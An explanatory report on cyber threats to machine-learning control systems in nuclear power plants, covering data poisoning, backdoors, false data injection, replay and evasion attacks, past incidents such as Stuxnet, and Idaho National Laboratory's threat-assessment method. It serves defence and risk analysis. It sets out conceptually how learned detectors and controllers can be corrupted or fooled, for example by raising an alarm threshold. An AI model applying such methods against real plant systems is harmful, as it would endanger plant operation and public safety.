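# Cyber threats to machine-learning-driven control systems in nuclear power plants

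## Learned components in a nuclear plant and where they can be attacked

Designers of advanced nuclear reactors propose to run part of a plant with software that learns from data. This software would monitor the plant's measurements, recognise faults, predict what happens next and choose a response, with few or no people on site. *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023) describes a proposal to use it to control individual subsystems of a plant. An attacker could corrupt the software by altering the data it learns from, the measurements it reads or the model itself.

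A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data by machine learning rather than from hand-written rules. An *autonomous control system* combines learned components to diagnose the plant and choose control actions with little or no human input. Designers often build one from *digital twins*, which are models of a plant, or of one component, updated with live measurements. *Operational technology* refers to the computers and networks that measure and drive physical equipment, whether or not they include learned components.

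### Control and protection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "instrumentation and control" to cover everything from the sensors to the devices that move mechanical equipment, along with the operators' interfaces. Much of this works in loops. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target value, and an actuator adjusts the equipment to reduce the difference. Operators monitor the process, adjust the target, and can take manual control.

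The water level in a steam generator must stay within limits. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core runs through the steam generator's tubes and boils separate water around them. The steam drives the turbine, and pumps send in feedwater to replace the water that boils off. If the level falls too far, the tubes are uncovered and may overheat. If it rises too far, the steam carries moisture towards the turbine.

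The *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, training material published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how plants of Westinghouse design hold that level. The controller has three inputs: steam flow out, feedwater flow in, and the difference between the programmed and measured levels. It subtracts feedwater flow from steam flow, combines the result with the level difference, and moves the feedwater valve according to the total and how that total has accumulated over time. The programmed level rises from 33% of the measuring range at no load to 44% at 20% power, and stays there at higher power. The controller runs automatically from 15% power upwards, but an operator can set the valve manually at any time.

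When the turbine draws more steam, the water level at first rises even though more water is leaving, because the pressure drops and the steam bubbles in the boiling water expand. A controller that used only the level would cut the feedwater just when more is needed. Designers therefore delay the level signal, so that the controller responds first to the flow mismatch and corrects for the level once the swell has passed. Anyone can check this rule on the control diagram, but a learned component has to infer the effect from examples.

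The protection system leaves routine control to other systems. It compares measurements with fixed limits and rapidly shuts the reactor down when the plant crosses them, which is called a *reactor trip*, or scram. Each steam generator has three level channels for this purpose. The reactor trips if two of the three read too low, and if two read too high, the turbine trips and the feedwater shuts off. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes two complete and independent trains of circuits. Either train can cut power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods then fall into the core. If the protection system itself loses power, it goes into a safe or otherwise acceptable state.

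Engineers keep the protection system separate from ordinary control because it has to guard against control failures. A fault that could both push the level out of range and block the trip would defeat that purpose. In the Westinghouse design, the two sides still share some sensors. Some control signals come from protection channels through amplifiers that pass signals only one way, so a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side does not affect the protection side. The NRC ties this arrangement to Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria, the basic US design requirements for nuclear plants. The designers also assume that the failure of a shared instrument could upset the plant and disable one protection channel at the same time, so they require the protection system to withstand a further independent failure.

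A corrupted learned component on the control side can send the feedwater valve the wrong way, but it cannot change a trip limit through the isolation. If the true level leaves the permitted band, the trip occurs regardless of the component's output. The plant is still not immune to attack, because an unwanted trip interrupts electricity generation. The design reasoning above also assumes that failures are accidental and independent, whereas an attacker can cause related faults deliberately.

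### The decision loop

*Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an autonomous control system would run a fictional advanced reactor. The work comes from three universities and Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. The system's control loop has five steps: detect, predict, select a strategy, recommend and execute.

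Suppose a feedwater pump begins to wear out. Detection marks the latest readings from all the sensors as abnormal, ideally as pump wear. Prediction estimates how long the pump can keep working and how the water level will change in the meantime. Strategy selection weighs the possible responses (lower the power, start a standby pump, carry on until the next planned outage) against the plant's goals. Recommendation turns the preferred strategy into specific commands, and execution sends them to the controllers and actuators. In a plant with a staffed control room, a person can approve or block the commands before execution, but in the fictional plant the software replaces the operators and no human approval is required.

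Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early error can spread through all of them. Spirito and colleagues give the example of a false steam-generator level reading that misleads detection, then prediction, and ends in a wrong control command. A robust detector may prevent this by attributing one odd reading to a failed sensor, which leaves the decision step no reason to act. When corrupted data does get through, Spirito and colleagues judge that it at best undermines the plant's goals and at worst triggers a safety event. If algorithms are corrupted, staff may also lose confidence in the whole system until they work out which parts they can trust.

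Spirito and Lamb (2023), in *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, divide the work among digital twins differently. Two cover the whole plant, one to detect malfunctions and the other to choose a control strategy. Two more cover a single component. One distinguishes steady operation from a transient (a change from one state to another), and the other forecasts the component's inputs and outputs to check that it will stay within its limits.

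### What the models do with the water level

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it only on normal operation, so it learns which readings go together. For example, at steady power, feedwater flow matches steam flow and the water level sits at its programmed value. If the network receives a feedwater flow far below the steam flow but an unchanged level, the rebuilt readings will differ from the actual input. The detector raises an alarm when the size of this difference, the *residual*, exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. The malfunction detector in Spirito and Lamb is of this type.

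An autoencoder can detect a previously unseen fault but cannot identify it. Spirito and colleagues describe a way to identify faults using detectors that learn from normal data. One model is trained on normal data plus data from a worn feedwater pump, and another on normal data plus data from a worn condenser. If new readings trigger an alarm in the second model but not the first, the pump is the more likely cause.

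A *classifier* picks a label from a fixed list, such as "normal at full power", "normal at 80% power" or "feedwater pump degradation". It learns from past records with those labels. It can be very accurate on faults in its list, but it gives any other fault the wrong label or none. It is hard to prove that a library of past failures is complete, so most detection models learn from normal data alone, according to Spirito and colleagues.

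A *forecaster* estimates the level some time ahead from recent readings. During the swell, a forecaster trained mostly on steady operation, with few load changes, may well predict that the level will keep rising when the steam generator is in fact losing water. Forecasting when a pump will fail is harder still because records of equipment running all the way to failure are scarce, and the literature relies on statistical methods for it.

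A *reinforcement-learning controller* learns by trial and reward, normally in a simulator. If it controls the water level, the reward might fall as the level moves away from its programmed value and each time the valve moves needlessly. Over many trials the controller learns a policy, a rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. Its output is the valve movement itself, whereas an autoencoder's residual or a classifier's label needs other software to act on it. Spirito and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their fictional system. Spirito and Lamb choose strategies with a decision tree, which is much easier to read.

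### Three things to change: D, x and θ

Write D for the training data, θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), and x for the current measurements. A learning algorithm A turns data into parameters. The fitted model h turns measurements into an output y, and a decision rule π turns the output into an action a:

θ = A(D),  y = h_θ(x),  a = π(y)

For the steam generator, x might contain the level, the two flows and the steam pressure at one moment, y might be a fault label or a forecast level, and a would be a valve position. A reinforcement-learning controller combines h and π into one function.

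*Data poisoning* alters the training data D. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018), a general paper that does not discuss power plants, describes how the learner runs its usual algorithm on the altered data D′ and arrives at a wrong model, θ′ = A(D′). If a worn pump's records are labelled "normal", the classifier learns to classify worn pumps as normal. Zhu also describes an adversary who alters a reinforcement learner's rewards so that it comes to prefer an action of the adversary's choosing. That action need not be the worst one available.

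A *backdoor*, also called a trojan, is a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the model behaves normally or almost normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing θ directly.

*False data injection* changes x by replacing live measurements with false ones. In a *replay attack*, the false values are old, genuine measurements presented as current, so each is plausible on its own. An *evasion attack* also changes x, but only slightly, and it relies on a weakness in the model. In Zhu's formulation, the adversary looks for an x′ as close as possible to x for which h_θ(x′) differs from h_θ(x). For a forecaster, the two outputs must differ by more than the plant can tolerate.

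False data injection and evasion are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for defence. Under false data injection, the model may be working perfectly on inputs that don't match the plant's real state, and a better model fed the same numbers would give the same answer. Under evasion, the measurements remain almost true but the model produces the wrong output, so a more robust model helps. Authors also use these terms differently. Spirito and colleagues describe one case as a poisoning attack in which the adversary alters live readings on their way to an already trained model, which is false data injection by the definitions above.

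*Model tampering* directly changes θ or a setting used with the model. If an attacker sets an autoencoder's alarm threshold high enough, the autoencoder never raises an alarm, however well it reconstructs its input.

Some attacks extract information without changing anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four of these under privacy. *Model extraction* copies a model's behaviour or parameters. *Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record was in D, *property inference* finds out general facts about D, and *data reconstruction* recovers records from it. The immediate harm to a plant would be the exposure of confidential operating data. The larger worry is that knowledge of a model can help an adversary prepare other kinds of attack.

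*Adversarial reprogramming*, a term in the title of Spirito and Lamb's paper, usually means feeding a model inputs that make it perform a task other than the one it learned. It changes x but not θ.

### Why unaltered software can still be unsound

A common safeguard for industrial software is to compare the installed copy with the supplier's release. If the two match bit for bit, nobody has changed the program since its release. For a controller like the one in the NRC manual, this check gives considerable assurance, because an engineer reviewed the released version and its rules specify what the valve will do for given flows and a given level.

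The comparison covers less for a learned component. The released copy contains what the learning algorithm produced from D, so if D held false records, an exact copy of θ preserves the resulting errors. A reviewer cannot rule out such errors by reading θ, which may consist of many thousands of numbers, none with a specified correct value. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues note that the statistical, data-based nature of these systems opens routes of attack beyond those that ordinary software faces.

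| Attack | What changes | Would comparison with the released copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning before release | D, and through it θ | No; the installed θ matches the released θ |
| Backdoor | D or θ | Only if somebody changed θ after release |
| False data injection, including replay | x | No |
| Evasion | x | No |
| Model tampering | θ or settings | Yes, if it happened after release and the comparison covers the settings |
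| Extraction and inference | Nothing | No |

Ordinary accuracy tests, which count a model's errors on data it did not see in training, can expose crude poisoning, because a model that has learned something badly false will tend to make more errors. They are much weaker against a backdoor, because the test data will probably not contain the pattern that triggers it. They can also miss poisoning when the test records come from the same corrupted source as the training records, because the model's output will match the corrupted records.

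### How a wrong output comes back as an input

In an image classifier, a mistake usually ends with the wrong label. In a plant the label leads to an action, the action changes the plant, and the changed plant produces the next measurements. Write s for the plant's true state at a given time step t. Control engineers express the plant's own behaviour as a function of its state and of the action taken, much as Zhu does:

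s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

The next measurement x_(t+1) then depends on s_(t+1), and so on the action that the model has just caused.

Feedback can correct a single misreading. If the controller misreads the level once and opens the valve too far, the level rises, the next true reading shows the rise, and the controller closes the valve again. It can't correct a lasting error this way, because it never gets a true reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level reading stays 5 points below the true level and the programmed level is 44%. A controller that removes every steady gap will add water until the reading matches the programmed 44%, when the true level is 49%. With a larger error, the true level could reach the high limit. The turbine would then trip and the feedwater would shut off, provided that the protection channels still read the true level.

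A wrong action can also move the plant into conditions that D hardly covers. The model may then handle even genuine measurements badly, and its accuracy figures may not apply because they come from more ordinary operation. Investigators may later find the record confusing because it contains true readings of a disturbed plant, and the first false value may appear only briefly.

Some learners keep updating θ as new data arrive, and Zhu treats each new item as an input that moves the model from its current parameters to the next. If a plant retrains its models on its own operating history, the inputs x it records during operation become part of the training data D. False data injection that corrupts a level reading then becomes data poisoning as well, and its effect on the model can outlast the attack.

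## Recorded cyber incidents and how plants use AI today

Malicious software has reached computers at nuclear sites several times since 2003. In the best-known cases, it did not change how a power reactor ran. The only one of these cases that caused physical damage was at a uranium enrichment plant, and none involved a machine-learning component. As of 2026, nuclear power plants use AI mostly to search, check and draft documents, so attackers have had very few machine-learning components to target.

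### Five incidents from 2003 to 2019

| Incident | Reached | Not reached | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, United States, 2003 | A safety display and the plant's process computer | Analogue instruments and the protection system | None; the reactor was already shut down |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, discovered 2010 | Controllers of the centrifuges | Not applicable (no power reactor on the site) | Centrifuges broke |
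| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea, 2014 | Business computers with staff records and technical documents | Reactor controls, according to the company | None |
| Gundremmingen, Germany, 2016 | A display computer for the machine that moves fuel | Reactor controls and the protection system | None |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | The administrative network | Control systems | None |

In January 2003, an untargeted worm spreading across the internet clogged the network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant with traffic. Operators lost a display of the reactor's main safety measurements for nearly five hours and the process computer for about six. The reactor had been out of service for repairs since the previous year, and analogue instruments still worked. The same outage would matter more at a plant with an autonomous control system, because the software would lose its measurements and there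 might be nobody in the control room to read the analogue instruments.

Stuxnet, the malware at Natanz, is the only one of the five that broke equipment. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It altered the controllers so that the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, ran at damaging speeds. Meanwhile it showed the operators recorded readings from normal operation, a technique called a replay attack. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. The controllers followed hand-written rules, so Stuxnet is not direct evidence about attacks on machine learning. But a learned fault detector that received the same recorded readings would probably have missed the attack too.

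The attackers in South Korea took and published staff records and technical documents, including reactor drawings, and threatened to do worse if the company did not shut some of its reactors. The company found no intrusion into its control systems, and South Korean prosecutors later blamed North Korea. At Gundremmingen, staff found common malware on a computer dating from 2008. The malware needed an internet connection to work, and the computer had none.

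The malware at Kudankulam also collected data. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, it got into the administrative network but could not reach the controls because that network was separate from the operational technology. The case is often cited, rightly, as a success for isolation. At Davis-Besse, Natanz and Gundremmingen, however, malware got onto computers that their owners thought were isolated from the internet. Isolation is also becoming harder to maintain. In a white paper that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos says it expects nuclear operators to rely less on isolation as they upgrade or retire old equipment.

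Some incidents may well have never become public. *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, a study by the UK policy institute Chatham House (summarised by the trade outlet NS Energy), found that operators disclose little, partly for fear of exposing weaknesses and partly for fear of public reaction, and that regulators usually discuss a gap only with the operator concerned. At Kudankulam, a plant official dismissed reports of an attack the day before the operator confirmed it had found malware. Risky practices can also last for years. The UK fuel-cycle site Sellafield pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over cybersecurity gaps between 2019 and 2023, after inspectors had repeatedly flagged the site.

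### What AI does at plants in 2026

Most of the AI that plants have publicly described works on documents. In 2026, the US company Atomic Canyon launched an assistant called NIVA for the country's nuclear plants. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon trained its models on public NRC information, and NIVA combines those models with the industry's own operating records and procedures for correcting equipment faults. One tool answers questions about plant knowledge, another covers operating experience, and a third, for troubleshooting, is in development.

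Plants piloted Atomic Canyon's virtual assistants for six months, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. Atomic Canyon had installed an earlier product at California's Diablo Canyon plant in November 2024, reportedly the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant.

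Developers use similar tools before a plant is built. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, said in October 2026 that the company, which is building the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check its designs and help with permit papers. *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) quotes him and Jackson Harter, an Idaho National Laboratory scientist who built reference models for the NRC's evaluation of Natrium. Harter uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. He estimates that it gets him perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, and the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. A University of Wyoming team plans to use a language model to pass data between established simulations of heat in nuclear fuel and catch common errors. The model would not make decisions of its own.

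The Japanese operator TEPCO has developed an AI system for the paperwork that regulators require before a reactor can restart. About 100 specialists spent several months preparing some 70,000 pages for one reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, according to Fakti.bg's *Japan develops artificial intelligence to speed up nuclear power plant restarts*, which relays a report in the Nikkei newspaper.

The US Department of Energy credits software from Blue Wave AI Labs with saving two Constellation plants millions of dollars per reactor per year, according to Cipher News' *Nuclear AI*. The company estimates that the software could save up to $80 million a year if all 32 US boiling water reactors used it, or $2.5 million each. These figures come from the project's funder and the software's seller, but the prospect of such savings may lead more plants to adopt it.

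None of these descriptions includes a connection to plant controls. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described wider use, telling NDTV that nuclear plants already have a lot of AI in design, safety and "a number of operations", but he did not describe software that moves equipment. A learned controller might have little to connect to at US reactors. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) says the digital technology at other reactors is mostly in the sensors, not the controls. Purdue has a reason to stress this contrast, but it fits what the industry has announced.

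A document assistant can still do harm through the people who use it. If someone altered a maintenance record, the assistant could pass the error on to a technician, who might then adjust equipment incorrectly. Having a second person check the work, or comparing it with the approved procedure, could catch the error before it affected the plant. An assistant that can search a plant's procedures and engineering records also creates a confidentiality risk, because it gives an intruder an easy way to find the kind of material that the attackers in South Korea published.

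### Learned controllers and real equipment

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces research on learned reactor control back to at least the 1990s. Many designs are for load-following, in which a reactor raises and lowers its power to match demand. In several recent studies, reinforcement-learning controllers followed power changes better than a conventional controller with fixed settings.

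Much of this work takes place in software. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024) studied a very small reactor with rotating drums around its core. One side of each drum absorbs neutrons, so turning the drum speeds up or slows down the chain reaction. The researchers used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms to train controllers on a *surrogate*, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow physics simulation. The controllers had to find drum positions that spread power evenly over six parts of the core and kept the chain reaction steady as the fuel burned up. They did so quickly, which the researchers consider promising for real-time autonomous control. But the surrogate gives an attacker another target, because a controller trained on a false model of the reactor will learn the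 wrong positions.

The closest a real reactor has come to using a learned controller was in July 2026 at PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor in Indiana, which has about the power output of ten microwave ovens. Researchers linked it to computers at Idaho National Laboratory and to a commercial cloud service in Virginia. The linked system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor, smoothing out small power fluctuations without anyone on site moving the rod by hand. The team began with an automatic control loop and then used a reinforcement-learning model to make it more autonomous.

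It is unclear whether the learned model itself moved the rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) places the model in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model as the simulator. Both accounts are consistent with the model sending commands to the real rod, but also with the ordinary control loop moving the rod while the model controlled only a simulation. The laboratory claims a first for remote, automatic control across separate sites, but not for machine learning.

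The reactor's own safety controls could override the rod commands throughout. Larger plants separate control from protection in the same way, but here the measurements and rod commands crossed several states, so an attacker could have tried to alter them without being near the reactor. The team had demonstrated secure communications for the reactor in 2025, before it sent rod commands this way.

Designers of small modular reactors, which factories would build largely as standard units, want remote operation to be routine. Purdue expects one control centre to operate many reactors. According to NS Energy's summary of a Chatham House study, these reactors have both security advantages and disadvantages. Designers can build in protections that older plants had to add later, and shorter design cycles let them remove some weaknesses early. But operators need remote access, which rules out complete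 isolation. The designs are also more standardised, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one unit may be able to use it against others.

China has set out the most ambitious plan. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI architecture for the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes the newspaper China Daily on the architecture's five layers: shared data infrastructure, models of the physical system, control of that system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". AI would be used from design through operation and maintenance. The researchers also plan a platform for verifying the engineering.

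The control layer would put learned software much closer to equipment than a document assistant does. If "continuous evolution" means retraining on operating data, false measurements could also become false training data. Zaremba objects that large language models lack the transparency that nuclear safety requires. This objection applies less to a small learned controller with a narrow task, because engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. ADANES' AI architecture is still a proposal, and it is not yet clear how much authority its control layer would have over a working reactor.

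### Why the absence of attacks tells little

No confirmed attack on a learned component at a nuclear plant is publicly known. To see how little that proves, suppose that attacks on each component occur at a steady average rate of λ per year, and that a fraction p of them is detected and made public. After N component-years (the number of components times the years each has been in use), the chance of a clean public record is:

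P(no known attack) = e^(−λpN)

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest attack rate reasonably consistent with the clean record, about λ = 3/(pN). In a hypothetical case of ten components used for two years each, N = 20. If every attack became known, the rate could still be as high as 0.15 attacks per component per year, or about one every seven years. If only a quarter became known, it could be as high as 0.6, or about one every twenty months.

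Few nuclear plants have machine-learning components that can influence equipment, so the number of systems exposed to such attacks is probably small. The chance that an attack would be detected and reported is probably small too. Chatham House found that the industry shares little about its incidents, and a planted backdoor might go unnoticed for years.

The assumption of a steady rate is also optimistic, because attackers choose their targets and could gain much less from a document assistant than from a controller. Even a long record without incidents for today's tools would therefore be weak evidence about the risk to a future reactor where learned software controls a valve.

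### Official judgements of the threat

Chatham House sees "only a small possibility" that a cyber operation would cause a loss of reactor control leading to a meltdown or a significant release of radiation. It cites the many layers of protection at a plant, including backup cooling. It worries more about stolen information, broken equipment and interrupted electricity supply. NS Energy adds that a large plant's heavy rotating machinery helps keep the grid's frequency steady, so losing the plant can make blackouts more likely even when there is enough power to meet demand.

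The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The 2025 edition treated a cyber-attack on civil nuclear sites as a separate risk. Pashby (2026) reports in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* that the new edition groups it with other malicious attacks under threats from states. The government also warns in the new edition that AI can automate cyber-attacks, making them faster and easier for less capable attackers to carry out.

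EDF, which runs the UK's nuclear power stations, replied that the register's scenario does not involve a safety risk. In the passages EDF quoted, the attack disrupts normal operation only indirectly, while investigators confirm that the systems critical to safety and security are unaffected. EDF has an interest in a reassuring reading, but it was quoting the government's own text.

The UK government's *Cyber attack* entry for civil nuclear, an earlier version of the scenario, similarly describes an attack that could require a controlled shutdown as a protective measure, with a temporary loss of supply to the grid. The news site The Record noted that the older register included radioactive contamination beyond the site only as an "extremely unlikely" worst case of a conventional attack.

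In these scenarios, an operator who cannot tell what an intruder changed may have to stop the plant until someone finds out. Learned components would make this harder to determine, because matching the supplier's copy does not show that they are safe. Investigators might have to trace the training data and test the model again before they could trust it, and the plant could lose more electricity output to the investigation than to the intrusion. A plant that can switch to a simple rule-based controller in the meantime would lose much less output.

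Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV in 2026 that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants." IAEA (2025) lists new coordinated research on the computer security of AI applications for nuclear technologies. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that participants will develop ways to find weaknesses, protect AI systems and assess their security, and names data manipulation as one of the risks. VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026), an account of a June workshop at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes AI as changing cybersecurity faster than traditional nuclear regulation can follow.

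### Attackers who use AI

An attacker can use AI against a plant that has none of its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. *AI-powered malware 'highly likely' to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026) reports the forecast from the NCSC's annual review of November 2026. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the attackers demand payment to restore them. An attack on a hospital's or an airport's files would fulfil the forecast, so it gives little information about the threat to reactor controls.

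The NCSC also expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in legacy technology across critical infrastructure at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which covers a speech by the centre's head. This forecast is especially relevant to old nuclear plants, because plants run for decades and keep some of their equipment for just as long. Unusual control software used to give them some protection because few outsiders understood it, but Chatham House found that this protection has weakened as operators have bought more standard commercial software.

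The NCSC does not think that AI has led to new kinds of attack. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, it received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in the year, 80 of them nationally significant, and most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak credentials or tricking people. AI helps attackers find these weaknesses faster and in more places. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. That assessment predates the AI systems of 2026, so it is a poor basis for reassurance now.

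None of these forecasts distinguishes between breaking into a network and controlling what happens in a plant. To push a steam generator's water level out of range, an attacker also has to know how the level responds to the valve and how the operators or their software will react. AI may also help the attacker work this out, particularly if they have stolen the plant's documents.

The NCSC and Dragos differ on when adopting AI will add to the risk. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports the NCSC's view that critical infrastructure operators have already given attackers more targets by adopting AI. Dragos sorts threats to nuclear sites by year from 2026 to 2028, with a final group for risks that may appear in 2029 or later. It places threats that come mainly from adopting AI in that final group. The later date fits reactor controls, which barely use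 machine learning so far, but the NCSC's view fits better for the document assistants already in use.

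## Threat assessments made on paper

Most machine-learning controllers for nuclear plants are still proposals, so analysts seldom have equipment to test or incidents to study, and they work from diagrams and parts lists. They ask what an attacker could change, who would be capable of it, and how the plant would respond. *Cyber Risk Considerations for Nuclear Digital I&C Systems* (Eggers, 2024) similarly divides cyber risk analysis into consequence, threat and vulnerability. An analyst's starting point affects which attacks look important.

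### Idaho National Laboratory's method

Idaho National Laboratory published a threat assessment method for autonomous reactors in March 2021 and presented it the next month in a talk, *Cyber Threat Assessment Methodology for Autonomous and Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors* (2021). Spirito and colleagues apply it in their catalogue of use cases, or worked scenarios. The method has five steps, and the main example runs in this order:

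1. Describe the target and what it does.
2. Draw its parts and the data that pass between them.
3. List its processes, components and functions, and mark everything an attacker might go after.
4. Assess the threat to the processes, such as the decision loop.
5. Assess the threat to individual components and functions.

Steps 4 and 5 each have three phases. The analysts list ways to subvert the target, work out what skills, money and access each would take, and choose controls and plan a response. They repeat the cycle until they think they understand the system well enough, with no fixed rule for when to stop.

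Assessing processes and assessing components are separate steps that find different problems. In the process-level example, the attacker wants to stop the plant from producing electricity reliably. Distorted data about the control rods reach the autonomous system, which shuts the reactor down unnecessarily. Each piece of software may have worked as intended, so a search for flaws in individual components could miss the attack.

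### A list of things to protect

The example's target is a digital twin that diagnoses the fictional plant's condition and selects strategies. Its supplier, the fictional Acme Corporation, provides a full account of how it designed and built the system. Spirito and colleagues go through this account and mark each possible target.

| Kind of target | Marked in the example | What needs protecting |
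|---|---|---|
| Data | Live measurements, the database that stores them, the knowledge base of strategies | Their accuracy, and a record of who changed them |
| Algorithms | Classifiers, strategy software, the tools used to build both | The code and the fitted parameters |
| Suppliers | Acme Corporation and its quarterly strategy update | Every delivery to the plant |
| People | Acme's experts and the reactor's design team | Their access, and their ability to recognise manipulation |
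| Interfaces | Specifications for the data coming in and the commands going out | The documents as well as the connections |

An ordinary inventory of plant equipment would leave out many of these. Acme's experts determine what the classifiers learn without ever needing to visit the site. Each quarterly update also gives an outside company a chance to change how the plant chooses its strategies. If Acme sold the twin as a closed product, the analysts would have to leave much of the table blank, which is a good reason to ask for this information before signing a contract.

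Spirito and colleagues advise analysts to rank the listed targets by how easy they seem to attack and by the consequences of an attack. They give priority to the links between the classifiers, the strategy software and the software that issues commands, because developers often write such algorithms without guidance on good practice.

### One target through all three phases

At Acme, for example, machine-learning specialists write and test the classifiers using a database of training records that nuclear engineers supplied. A colleague reviews the finished code, and two people must approve it before it enters the production version.

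In the first phase, the analysts look for ways to corrupt this work. An attacker could target the development software, the outside code it depends on, the computers, the training records, or the specialists and engineers. For example, the attacker might relabel the records of a worn feedwater pump as normal.

The second phase concerns the attacker. Spirito and colleagues estimate that this kind of attack would take at least two months of funded preparation. The attackers would need to know how companies that employ data scientists work, and they would need help from specialists in autonomous reactor systems and in the weaknesses of learning algorithms. To deceive Acme's staff, they would also need some knowledge of the company's internal security, from an insider or stolen documents.

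In the third phase, the analysts choose countermeasures. Acme should restrict access to the development environment and the training data. It should record code changes and deliveries so that nobody can later deny making them, and check the integrity of software in development and production. Staff with privileged access need training to recognise manipulation. The plant's incident response should combine reports of digital events, physical intrusions and suspicious approaches to staff, since one attack might produce all three.

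These measures protect the code better than the training data. The two-person rule applies to code, and Spirito and colleagues describe no equivalent for the data. Restricted access would keep out a stranger, but it wouldn't stop an engineer with a legitimate login from entering false labels, whether by mistake or under pressure. A second engineer might catch false labels by checking a sample against maintenance records.

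### The other use cases

Another use case concerns sensors at a small reactor on a military base. The rules require operators to reduce power after more than five anomalies in an hour, so false alarms alone could force a reduction. Another examines the decision loop and estimates the skill needed to attack its hardware, software, models and connections. The last considers six attack scenarios for a reactor vendor's machine-learning systems, including some against cameras and door controls.

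According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University received the six scenarios the following year, and each team subverted a learned model. These results confirm that such attacks can work on prototypes, but they do not confirm the estimates of how hard the attacks would be at a guarded plant.

### Sorting attackers into tiers

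For the second phase, Spirito and colleagues provide a scale of attackers with six tiers in three classes. Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory that also analyses threats to control systems, explains that such scales make analysis simpler and more objective by dividing capabilities, which vary continuously, into a few discrete levels.

| Tier | Attackers | Investment for the class |
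|---|---|---|
| I | People who depend on tools made by others | $0 to over $10,000 |
| II | People who write their own tools but use published weaknesses | Same class as tier I |
| III | People who find new weaknesses and choose targets narrowly | $1,000 to over $10 million |
| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Same class as tier III |
| V | States that plant weaknesses in commercial products | $1 million to over $1 billion |
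| VI | States that combine cyber, military and intelligence operations | Same class as tier V |

The ranges overlap so much that a budget of $5 million fits two of the classes. The tiers also do not measure what an attacker knows about reactors or machine learning, although Spirito and colleagues say that their six machine-learning scenarios require knowledge of both. A tier III group that includes a former plant engineer might therefore threaten a learned controller more than a better-funded tier IV group that has no such engineer.

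For the decision loop, Spirito and colleagues estimate that misleading the system through false measurements takes high skill, because the attacker would have to change several of them consistently. They estimate that attacking the models themselves takes only medium skill. However, that rating assumes the attacker already has detailed access to the models or their vendor, and getting this access may be the hardest part. The ratings also date from 2021, before the AI systems that now help people find weaknesses in software.

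### Kill chains and catalogues of attacks

An analyst who lists threats from scratch will miss some. Several general frameworks help, although none was written for learned components in nuclear plants.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. In the first, the attackers get into a network and learn how the site works. In the second, they develop and test an attack on the physical process, then deliver it and carry it out. Making equipment do something specific is harder than breaking into an office network, so defenders may have weeks or months between the two stages to notice an intruder. Data poisoning fits this order poorly, because an attacker could corrupt Acme's training records before the plant was built and might never enter the plant's network.

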